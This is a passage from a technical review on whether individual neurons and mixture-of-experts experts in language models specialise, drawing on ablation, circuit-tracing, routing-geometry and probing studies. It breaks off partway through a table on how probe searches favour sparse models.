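Editing a layer with ROME did not work better when the fact had been located there. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between a fact's measured location and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the fact's measured location raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for location to explain. But the study also covered other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and location never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

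Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that editing one layer can override what the others contribute. Their experiments concern whole layers, so the result may not hold for neurons. But it does undermine the common argument that if changing part of a model changes its answer, that part normally produces the answer.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A stricter test is to ablate every neuron outside a chosen set and check whether the model can still do a task, then ablate only the set and check again. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to circuits, which are small sets of units and the connections between them that account for a behaviour.

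The main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer *have* to *has*. Let m be the difference between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong verbs, averaged over test sentences. Write M for the whole model, C for the model when every candidate unit outside the circuit has its average activation, C̄ for the reverse, in which only the circuit's units do, and ∅ for the model when all candidates do. Then

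Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 (despite the name, lower completeness is better). Suppose that m is 5 for the whole model and 1 when all candidates are ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the other units alone give 1.2, its completeness is 0.05, and the circuit accounts for nearly all of the behaviour. But if the others give 4, its completeness is 0.75, and other neurons can produce most of the behaviour without it. Measuring both therefore reveals some of the redundancy that a single ablation can miss.

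### Choosing the neurons

According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders often used the wrong neurons. These comparisons treated each coordinate of a feed-forward layer's output as a neuron, but that output comes after the down-projection, the matrix of write vectors that turns thousands of activations into one vector for the residual stream. Researchers call the activations before this step a privileged basis because the non-linear function acts on each one separately.

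In the extreme case, if only one neuron in a layer matters for a task and its write vector has non-zero entries in all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, a circuit built from activations needs one unit, while a circuit built from output coordinates may need thousands. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs.

The next difficulty is to find the right neurons among more than 450,000. Ablating each one separately would take too long. Integrated gradients, the technique behind the scores for knowledge neurons, needs several passes through the model and can be inaccurate in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which needs one backward pass. For a given sentence, RelP treats three things as constants:

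- the attention weights, which determine how much information each token takes from the others
- the number by which the model divides a vector when it rescales it
- the sigmoid factor in Swish, which is defined as Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z)

What remains consists only of additions and multiplications. A neuron's score is then

(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where v(x) is its activation on the sentence and v(x′) is its activation on a matching sentence whose subject has the opposite number. A neuron scores highly if its activation depends on the subject's number and the choice of verb depends on its activation.

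Gated neurons need a correction because, with the sigmoid factor fixed at s, their activation is s(g · x)(u · x), a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. If s is 1, g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is 6. Multiplying the input by the gradient assigns a credit of 6 to the gate side and 6 to the up side, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient to bring the total back to 6. Without this correction, the credit would double at every gated layer along a path. The simplified model serves only to choose the neurons, and all tests of faithfulness and completeness use the original model.

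With neurons chosen in this way, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers chose the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. They found similar results in two Gemma 2 models. This is strong evidence against the idea that neurons are too mixed up to be useful units. Even if the network represents some features in superposition, a particular behaviour may depend on only a small share of its neurons.

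But 200 neurons are far from one expert with one job. The candidates in each comparison were all of one type, so when they were neurons, the attention layers continued to work normally. The circuit therefore accounts for what the feed-forward neurons add, not the entire computation. A circuit that started from the top 1,000 neurons also needed about 100,000 connections between them to reach a faithfulness of 80%. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

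Some of the neurons had recognisable roles. One in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages, including Russian. Another, in layer 19, was strongly negative on plural subjects in English and positive on what appear to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Both roles involve grammatical number, but they are hard to describe as a single function.

### From Dallas to Austin

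Arora and colleagues also traced how an instruction-tuned version of the same model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to Austin. Their search found 257 neurons with high scores. They chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups. Six neurons concerned capitals, six concerned states, two concerned Dallas and two concerned Texas. Another four promoted the name of a capital, and three promoted *Austin* itself.

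Multiplying the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for states. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. This fits the proposed chain of reasoning, in which the model first identifies the state and then looks up its capital.

The six groups match those that other researchers had found in a different model using a type of transcoder. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand, already knew the earlier result, and left out the other 234. The labels also make the neurons seem more specific than they are. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "Austin" neuron responds to words ending in *un*. A multiplier of −4 can also push a neuron well outside its normal range. If that changes the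 answer, the neuron can influence it, but may not do so in ordinary use.

A test of one neuron avoids some of these problems. The researchers took the highest-scoring of the four neurons that promote a capital, and varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions of the same kind. On most of them, changing the neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from *Austin* to *Texas*. Few results support the single-neuron view so directly, because one neuron out of more than 450,000 controlled a step that recurs across many questions. But all 50 questions had almost the same wording, and the model could already name the state, so the neuron changed which of two answers prepared by other parts of the model ranked first.

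A neuron may also do the same job in tasks that seem unrelated. Arora and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 additions and looked for neurons whose scores depended on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one for each digit. One neuron in layer 28 contributed almost only when the sum ended in 7, yet its automatic description concerned years such as 2017 and 1797 in text about American presidents. Depending on which evidence one looked at, it could be labelled an arithmetic neuron or a history neuron, but it may just help the model to write a 7. If so, its role is narrow but isn't limited to one subject.

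### How many of the neurons are necessary

Reports of small circuits often show that removing a group of neurons changes an answer, without testing whether the whole group is necessary. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes one such demonstration by the company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with *Scar*. After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered *Simba*, and the probability of *Scar* fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

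To find out how much of such a group is necessary, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and tested all 4,096 possible subsets, using much smaller models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Some questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the first step alone, which asks who the main character is. The answer then began with the intermediate result, such as *Simba*, in 9 of 11 cases in two models and 8 of 10 in a third. Replacing 12 random neurons never reversed the model's preference.

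Changing a model's preference rarely required all 12 neurons. For the question about *The Lion King*, the smallest sufficient subsets had four, eight and seven neurons in the three models. For some other questions, one neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it. This was most common when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a slight preference after seeing some of the results. A group of neurons can therefore be sufficient to change an answer even when other groups could also change it.

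The effect of a subset was roughly the sum of its members' effects, but usually a little smaller, which suggests that the neurons' functions partly overlap. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues instead inferred cooperation when they disturbed groups of neurons in T5.

Yavuz also shows that a standard comparison with random neurons can wrongly suggest that selected neurons carry information about the subject of a question. In a test on capital cities with two possible answers, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the activations they had on questions about other cities, the preference hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so the preference depended on the neurons being active, but the model did not use them to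 distinguish one capital from another.

The neurons for the two-step questions were more specific, with strong effects on reworded versions of the same question and much weaker effects on other questions. But replacing their activations with ones from an unrelated question also considerably reduced the preference for the right answer. So part of their effect came from disrupting the right answer, whether or not the new activations were related to *Simba*.

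### Side effects and shared neurons

The ablations by Han and colleagues provide the best broad evidence on side effects. The table shows the accuracy lost in each domain, in percentage points.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
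| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Without the most important language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly kept their ability to reason. They wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions without the most important neurons for physical reasoning. The separation is clearest for language, while for physical and social reasoning the loss within the domain is only about four times the loss outside it.

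These figures probably understate how many neurons the tasks share, because of how the researchers selected them. They compared two versions of each problem with different answers and multiplied the change in a neuron's activation by its estimated effect on the answer. A neuron that is equally active on both versions scores zero, even if every task depends on it, so the method would miss neurons like those in the test on capital cities. Arora and colleagues found 12 similar neurons in Llama, which appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. They excluded these neurons by hand because the neurons seemed uninformative about any particular task. That is reasonable when tracing one task, but it leaves the clearest generalists out of the analysis.

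Research on multilingual models has found some neurons specific to one language and others shared between languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the activations of one language's neurons with their average activations on other languages. On a reading test with four possible answers, two models' accuracy in the targeted language fell by about five percentage points from 47.0% and 45.2%, a loss of 22% and 27% of their accuracy above chance. No other language lost more than 2.4 points. The effect was close to zero for Chinese because the method found almost no neurons that served Chinese alone, and most of the neurons it found for Chinese also served Japanese.

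*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that ablating neurons in three models mainly affected the targeted language or culture. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), the neurons that move a model's internal representations between languages were only partly specific to one language, and many served several languages, especially related ones.

Finding a neuron that responds to one language doesn't necessarily make it possible to improve the model in that language. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) describes attempts to do this by changing the neurons' activations or by fine-tuning them. Neither produced meaningful gains. Changing the activations often disrupted information that the model needed for the task, although setting them to zero did little harm. The researchers blame polysemantic neurons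 for the disruption, and suggest that a value of zero may not switch a neuron off. Redundancy could also explain why zeros did so little. There is some evidence for it in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), where later layers often made up for damage to syntax neurons in earlier layers.

Amplifying neurons tends to cause clearer side effects than removing them. In *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026), multiplying the activations of 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5 lowered the fluency of the model's poetry by 8 to 12 percentage points, while amplifying poetry neurons in layer 21 had no meaningful effect on arithmetic. The difference may depend more on the neurons' layer than on how specialised they are. Changes made in layer 8 reach every later layer, whereas by layer 21 the model has already done most of its arithmetic.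 If so, a neuron near the output can look more specialised only because fewer layers depend on it.

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports the effects of strengthening the neurons for two tasks in Llama 2-7B. Strengthening the neurons for judging sentiment improved performance on that task by 10.7% but reduced it on commonsense questions by 11.8%. Strengthening the commonsense neurons improved commonsense performance by 10.7% but reduced sentiment performance by 18.3%. In both cases, the loss on the other task was larger than the gain.

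The same study found that a higher probability for the right answer can be misleading too. An earlier method for selecting neurons raised this probability on 245 multiple-choice questions, but on 151 of them it also raised the probability of at least one wrong answer, so some of those neurons may promote answers of any kind. With the study's own method, a wrong answer also became more probable on 40 of 244 questions. This caution also applies to knowledge neurons, because Dai, Dong and colleagues relied mainly on the probability of the right answer when they amplified them.

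Neurons linked to behaviours that matter to safety often have a broader role than their name implies. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could reliably predict when it would hallucinate (state something plausible but false). These neurons were also predictive in the base model, before it was trained to follow instructions. Intervening on them changed how readily the model complied with requests that it should have questioned or refused. Hallucination may therefore be one result of a more general tendency to give people what they ask for. If so, suppressing the neurons would affect much more than factual accuracy.

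*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examines reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. It separates neurons that matter only for helpfulness or only for harmlessness from those that matter for both. The shared neurons make it harder to adjust one quality alone, because changing them is likely to affect the other.

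## Whether the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise

Calling a neuron a small expert is informative only if the experts in MoE models are themselves specialists. Despite the name, nobody assigns an expert a subject such as medicine or code. The router learns where to send tokens while the experts learn how to process them, and any specialisation has to emerge from this joint training.

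### Early reports

The first reports on large open models disagreed. Jiang and colleagues were surprised to find no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that Mixtral used for it. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, found that experts specialised in particular tokens, which tended to go to the same experts regardless of context. The OLMoE paper, however, reported that its model used markedly different experts for texts from different domains.

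Differences in training may explain part of this. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, suggest that Mixtral's experts differ so little because they probably began as copies of a trained dense layer, and that OpenMoE's training was too short. They also compared which experts processed the word *apple* in everyday text and in text about programming, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. The experts were much the same in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers, where a token's vector contains more information about its context.

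### Why similar tokens go to similar experts

Wang and colleagues argue that these patterns arise because a router must give nearly the same scores to tokens with nearly the same vectors. If P is the matrix whose rows are the router vectors, a token with vector x gets the scores Px, and the scores of two tokens, x and x′, differ by P(x − x′). A matrix can stretch a vector only by a limited factor, so this difference is small when x and x′ are close enough.

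The paper's version of this bound separates the directions that matter most in real text from the rest. Let Π be the projection onto the r directions that account for most of the size of the token vectors in a sample, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

‖Px − Px′‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ ‖Π(x − x′)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(x − x′)‖

The left side is the distance between the two sets of scores. On the right, ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in the main directions, and ‖Π(x − x′)‖ is the distance between the tokens in those directions. The last term covers the other directions and is small if the tokens hardly differ there.

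The bound does not rule out similar scores for distant vectors. In DeepSeekMoE 16B, for example, the router has only 64 vectors, so at least 1,984 of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions have no effect on its scores. Two tokens can be far apart in those dimensions and still get identical scores. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of tokens in five MoE models and found that close pairs had similar scores, while distant pairs had either similar or different ones. Similar vectors are therefore sufficient but not necessary for similar scores, although the paper's abstract describes them as both.

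Similar scores don't guarantee the same experts either, because a small change can swap two experts near the cut-off. Keeping only the main 1,200 of 2,048 directions in the token vectors usually left the top-ranked expert the same, but changed the sixth-ranked expert for more than 40% of tokens. The bound is also loose, as the scores of real tokens in DeepSeek-V2-Lite differed by far less than it allows.

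The same pattern held for whole passages. Among 100 passages of web text and 100 of mathematics, those with similar average vectors tended to use similar experts. Two passages from the same collection usually had more similar vectors than a web passage and a mathematical one. This would explain why domains such as those in OLMoE use different experts without any expert having learned a domain as such. Wang and colleagues conclude that specialisation comes from how the model arranges its representations, not from the routing mechanism.

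### How load balancing hides topics from the router

Load balancing complicates this account. Suppose that every token vector in a batch has the form xᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all the tokens and the ξᵢ average to zero. If the scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and the average weight of expert e over the batch is approximately

1/E + (1/E)(qₑ · μ − m)

Here E is the number of experts, qₑ is the router vector of expert e, and m is the average of qₑ · μ over the experts. The weights are equal only if μ has the same dot product with every router vector. In that case μ adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect which experts the router selects.

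If a batch contained only mathematics, μ would include the features that make text mathematical, and the balancing term would push the router to ignore them. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be why models lose topic specialisation when developers balance the load within small batches. The derivation assumes that balancing is the router's only training objective, so they expect only a partial effect in real models.

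The routers of gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which were trained with a balancing loss, responded weakly to the direction that token vectors share most. Two models trained without such a loss, Moonlight and Trinity Mini, did not show this. But those two also used a different optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, and Trinity Mini's token vectors didn't become more alike with depth. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

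### Different solutions to the same question

If experts specialised in recognisable tasks, one might expect two solutions to the same mathematical problem to use the same experts. Wang and colleagues tested three MoE models on solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition questions. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in at least one.

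When different models answered the same question, the sets of experts their solutions activated overlapped by about 60%. The overlap was about the same when one model answered different questions, and much higher when one model answered the same question repeatedly. The 60% figure means little by itself, because two random sets that each contained three quarters of the experts would overlap by about as much. The comparison is more informative, since changing which model wrote the solution altered the routing about as much as changing the question. All the texts were competition mathematics, so the experiment doesn't test whether changing the subject would have a larger effect.

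Routing can also change once a model starts generating text. While gpt-oss-20b was processing its input, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts in the later layers. A further test kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the ones that a single handwritten paragraph activated most. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but it rose substantially when the text also included an answer.

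Wang and colleagues suspect that this happens because gpt-oss begins almost every answer the same way, so its last layers prepare the same opening whatever the prompt. They found no comparable effect in a version of ERNIE-4.5 that doesn't write out its reasoning first. Studies that record routing only on short prompts can mislead, since experts that look interchangeable there may matter a great deal later.

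### A core of experts used in every domain

Several studies have found experts that don't seem to specialise in any domain. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) calls them a "standing committee", a small group of routed experts that receives most of the routing weight in every domain. Some experts outside the group respond more to particular subjects. *What Gets Activated* (2026) also reports a small set of generalists that are active across tasks. According to *MoE Lens*, DeepSeekMoE relies mainly on a few of its routed experts, even though it has shared experts for common knowledge.

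The geometric account can explain such a core. All texts share some properties, such as basic syntax, and if these give tokens a common direction, the router may send them to the same experts. But load balancing should make the router ignore that direction, so a strong core would mean that balancing had only partly worked. Wang and colleagues also point out that the studies of domain experts used short test questions, typically under 100 or 200 tokens, which are the inputs most likely to make experts look alike.

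A core may be less pronounced in other models. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) studied Command A+, a Cohere model with 218 billion parameters that uses eight of its 128 routed experts per layer for each token. The busiest 64 experts handled about 62% of the routing, compared with 50% if use had been even. Preventing the router from using the 32 experts most widely shared between domains lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by about 11 percentage points.

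Salomone and colleagues interpret the gradual decline as a sign that the shared experts are redundant. That reading is somewhat generous, since 11 points is a considerable loss. But the test had only 80 questions, and removing any quarter of a model's experts might do similar damage. The result does suggest that how heavily a model uses an expert is a poor guide to whether it needs that expert.

### Experts with many unrelated jobs

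Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) propose in *RouterInterp* that experts do specialise, but each in a collection of unrelated categories. They call this superposed specialisation, by analogy with superposition among neurons. They observe that text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many. An expert whose categories were related, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, would instead be a specialist in medicine.

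They give two reasons to expect this. One is that unrelated categories, like features in superposition, can share an expert with little interference because they rarely occur together. An expert that handles recipes and computer code can therefore apply a different transformation to each.

The other reason is load balancing. A document usually stays within one domain, so a small batch contains few domains. The balancing term rewards using all the experts evenly, and the router can do that only by spreading each domain across many of them. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about shared directions. The load-balancing explanation is less convincing for OLMoE, one of the two models in the study, because its batches contain four million tokens and presumably cover many domains.

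To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in the vectors that the router receives. For each expert, they selected the 20 features with the largest estimated effect on whether the router chose it. They had a language model describe each feature, then sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single coherent domain should have all its features in one cluster. If features fell into equal-sized clusters at random, 20 of them would occupy an average of

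50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters

The actual averages in the deepest layer tested were 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections of features, but much less coherent than specialists in one subject would be. One expert's description included "spices and herbs" as well as C and C++ preprocessor directives, and another's included medical conditions and electronic components.

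But both reference points are questionable. With 50 clusters, a broad field such as medicine could occupy several, so one cluster is too strict a prediction for a domain specialist. The chance figure assumes the clusters are equal in size. Unequal clusters would lower it and bring the real experts closer to random. The researchers also assigned each feature to at most one expert, so some features of an expert's main subject may have gone to other experts. The test is good evidence against experts with one narrow subject, but it can't easily distinguish an expert with a dozen unrelated functions from one with a broad field and a few extra functions.

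Better predictions of routing give some further support. The researchers had a language model combine up to 45 features into a description of each expert, and a second model used the description to judge whether the expert was active in a passage. F1 scores averaged 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Lists of the tokens that most often went to each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always answering yes would have scored 0.26. Descriptions of gpt-oss-20b's experts based on whole passages, without the autoencoder's features, averaged 0.42, so most of the improvement over token lists did not depend on the features. Even with the features, more than half of the positive judgements for gpt-oss-20b were wrong.

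This account could also reconcile the early reports. An expert may be active on most Spanish text even though most of the text that activates it is not Spanish, because Spanish is a small share of all text. Lasy and colleagues argue that studies of experts for languages, code or refusals show that an expert takes part in a task, but not that it does nothing else. The same caution applies to *The Expert Strikes Back*, which describes experts as fine-grained task specialists, such as an OLMoE expert that completes the rules of role-playing games.

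### Whether geometry rules out specialised functions

Under all three accounts, a topic such as medicine is too coarse to describe what most experts do. The accounts are also largely compatible, because a router that follows geometry can send several unrelated clusters of tokens to one expert, as superposed specialisation requires, and can also send tokens to a common core because of something they share.

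The geometric account is also compatible with experts having specialised functions. The bound holds for every linear classifier, including one that separates French from English perfectly. If the model's representations of French text lie in one region, a router that assigns tokens by geometry can give French its own expert. The bound also concerns only which tokens reach an expert, and what the expert does with them depends on its own weights.

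Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, tested whether experts that receive similar tokens do redundant work. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best described its tokens. In six MoE models, the directions for two experts differed about as much as one expert's overall directions differed from those for small regions of its own input. By this measure, experts don't divide the space of tokens into separate regions. However, in all 18 layers tested, the selected experts' directions described each token better than those of comparable alternative experts.

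The experts were not redundant, even though their inputs overlapped. The researchers kept the router's choices fixed in OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, and added the selected experts one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one. Adding the next expert improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In the last layer of OLMoE, the first addition lowered the loss by 0.091 and the last by 0.003.

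An improvement from adding an expert doesn't by itself show that experts have different functions, because the extra computation could explain it. Replacing experts is a better test. In the same OLMoE layer, replacing the seven lower-ranked experts raised the loss by 0.085 more than replacing the top one. The lower-ranked experts were therefore not interchangeable with their replacements, even though the directions of their inputs overlapped, but the experiment doesn't show what any of them did.

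*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* suggests that routing may depend on something more abstract than the subject of a text. It splits each token's vector into a part that determines routing and a part that doesn't affect it. In six MoE architectures, the part that doesn't affect routing preserved surface properties such as language, token identity and position, while the part that determines routing represented an abstract function that changed from layer to layer. If this is generally true, experts for particular languages should be uncommon, but the clearest specialists in Command A+ were a group for Arabic.

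### Removing experts

Records of routing can't establish that a model needs an expert for a particular job. Salomone and colleagues cite *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) for the finding that no routing statistic predicts how much removing an expert affects the model. In their own study, they chose groups of 16 experts that the router used unusually often for one of three languages or one of three abilities. They fixed these groups and their expected roles before stopping the router from using one group at a time.

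A group counted as a module if removing it raised the loss on its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts did, and if the largest side effect was at most a third of the main effect. The table shows side effects on other languages for the language groups and on other abilities for the other groups.

| Group | Rise in loss on its own text | Upper limit for random groups | Largest side effect |
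|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics passed on these averages, but only Arabic also passed when the researchers allowed for statistical uncertainty. The rise for Arabic amounts to a sixfold increase in perplexity. Spanish passed by 0.002 and code failed by 0.009, so a slightly different threshold would have changed how many groups passed. The mathematics group failed a separate test based on accuracy. Removing it lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematical problems and by 11 on general questions, which suggests that the two share experts. Those tests had only 25 and 80 questions, so the failure is weak evidence that the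 mathematics group isn't a module.

Each group also seems to consist of the same 16 expert numbers in all 32 layers, which may be a further problem. The researchers blocked each group in every layer, and they identify the two experts shared by the Spanish and Arabic groups only by number, as 30 and 86. Expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 30 in the next, so such a group would include many experts unrelated to its supposed role. Groups chosen separately in each layer might be considerably more selective.

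Command A+ may also be less specialised than other models. Its most-used experts overlapped by 0.49 on average for two languages and by 0.40 for a language and an ability. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has the same number of experts per layer, the overlap was 0.60 for two languages and 0.19 for a language and a task. Whole experts may be the wrong units to remove. When Zhou and colleagues removed the top 10% of neurons for code, drawn from many experts, scores on two programming tests fell to 0.4% or less in all six of their models.

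Some experts seem to matter for something much narrower than a language or an ability, such as a single fact. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for these experts using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. Switching off the experts it identified for a question left GLM-4.5-Air unable to answer that question in any language in 69 of 381 cases. Switching off the experts identified for a different question did only slightly more damage than switching off random ones, so the method was mostly not selecting experts that matter for all questions. This fits the idea that experts have many narrow functions, although in the other 82% of cases the model could still answer in at least one language.

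These experiments removed several experts at once. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) removed one expert at a time from a model with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts per layer. On suitable prompts, blocking one expert lowered the probability of words about time by 34%, and blocking another lowered the probability of place names and similar words by 23%. Blocking the experts for numbers and for connecting words such as *moreover* had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them for the test prompts.

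Blocking a random expert had no effect either, but this is a weak control. The model uses only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts for each token, so a random one would almost never have been active. A better comparison would block another expert that the router had selected for the same prompt. Each expert in this model is a single neuron, so the result provides little evidence about experts made of thousands of neurons.

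## Whether routing makes neurons more specialised

A neuron in a dense layer receives every token, whereas a neuron in a routed expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. This could make the neuron look more specialised in two ways. Training might give it weights that respond to fewer unrelated things, because it receives fewer of them. Or its weights might respond to as many unrelated things as a dense neuron's, but the router might remove most of the inputs that would have activated it, in which case the specialisation would belong to the neuron and the router together.

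### Superposition in toy models

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) built a model in which each expert is a small network of the kind Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. A router selects some of the experts for each input, and the model adds up their estimates of the feature values, weighted by the router.

The researchers compared four networks that each had 100 features to store and 20 dimensions in total. One was dense, and the others divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. To measure superposition, they added up the squared lengths of the feature vectors, which roughly counts the features a network represents, and divided by the number of dimensions. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and the figure fell as the number of experts rose.

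Two features can interfere only if the same expert represents both. In a dense network, 100 features form 4,950 pairs that might interfere. If four experts took 25 features each, only 1,200 such pairs would remain. But 25 features in five dimensions are just as crowded as 100 in 20, so dividing up the features doesn't by itself reduce crowding. The toy experts were less crowded because they represented fewer features. As a result, they made larger errors than the dense network at every level of feature sparsity, although the difference shrank as the number of experts grew.

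Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the reduction in superposition to sparser routing, but this comparison changed granularity and hardly changed the share of active experts, which was one in four, two in ten and five in twenty. Their evidence about the share comes from even smaller networks, with two or three features and one active expert, where they increased the total number of experts from one to two or three. The added experts mostly stored the feature under study with less superposition. As a feature became rarer or more important, dense networks also switched abruptly between ignoring it and superposing it, while networks with several experts changed more gradually.

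The paper calls these experts "more monosemantic" in the sense that they have less superposition. The compressed dimensions, like those in the original toy networks, have no activation function, so the term does not mean that each feature has its own neuron. The toy models therefore support the claim that routing can reduce superposition, but they don't test the single-neuron view.

Even in this simple setting, many experts did not specialise. The researchers trained 100 networks, each with ten experts, on 100 features. From ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of superposition, and 387 had exactly one. An expert with one such feature handled 9.6% of all inputs, 17.9% of those that contained the feature, and 67.2% of those that contained only that feature.

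An attempt to find the same effect in language models gave an ambiguous result. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a dense model and an MoE model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters, on a billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. They then trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of both models with a common list of features. Of these features, 910 belonged mainly to the MoE model, 3,226 mainly to the dense model, and 18,940 to both. The researchers conclude that MoE models have more specialised representations. But the MoE model's own features were active more often than the common ones, and the dense model's own features less often. A narrow feature should be active rarely, so these frequencies suggest the opposite, if anything. The researchers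 did not examine what the features represented.

### Probing neurons in twelve models

*The Expert Strikes Back* makes the broadest comparison of full-size models. Herbst, Wermter and Lee tested six dense models and six MoE models using k-sparse probes, as Gurnee and colleagues had, with 1 to 64 neurons. The 58 concepts covered parts of speech, elements of scientific papers written in LaTeX (a typesetting language), constructs in computer code, and surface properties of text such as capital letters. They collected 5,000 tokens for each concept, half of them examples of it.

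When matched by active parameters, the MoE models scored higher on nearly every concept. The gap was largest for single-neuron probes, which often scored close to 1 in MoE models, as one would expect if routing reduces superposition.

Herbst and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of routing from that of size. OLMoE-1B-7B uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, yet it scored well above OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses all seven billion. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored above its dense counterparts but below MoE models with sparser routing. The researchers conclude that neurons become more monosemantic as routing becomes sparser.

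*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports similar results with the same kind of probe for concepts related to adapting answers to a user. The gap between MoE and dense models was again wide when the probe used one neuron. On a separate measure of how well crosscoder features separated these concepts, Mixtral did not follow the pattern of the other MoE models.

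### How the search favours sparse models

These results depend on a search that gives MoE models many more chances at a high score. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of a dense model and on every expert in every layer of an MoE model, then kept the best score. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. The table shows what this implies for four of the models, assuming the router uses the experts evenly.

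| Model | Share of experts active | Places searched for each concept | Average tokens in each place |
|---|---|---|---|
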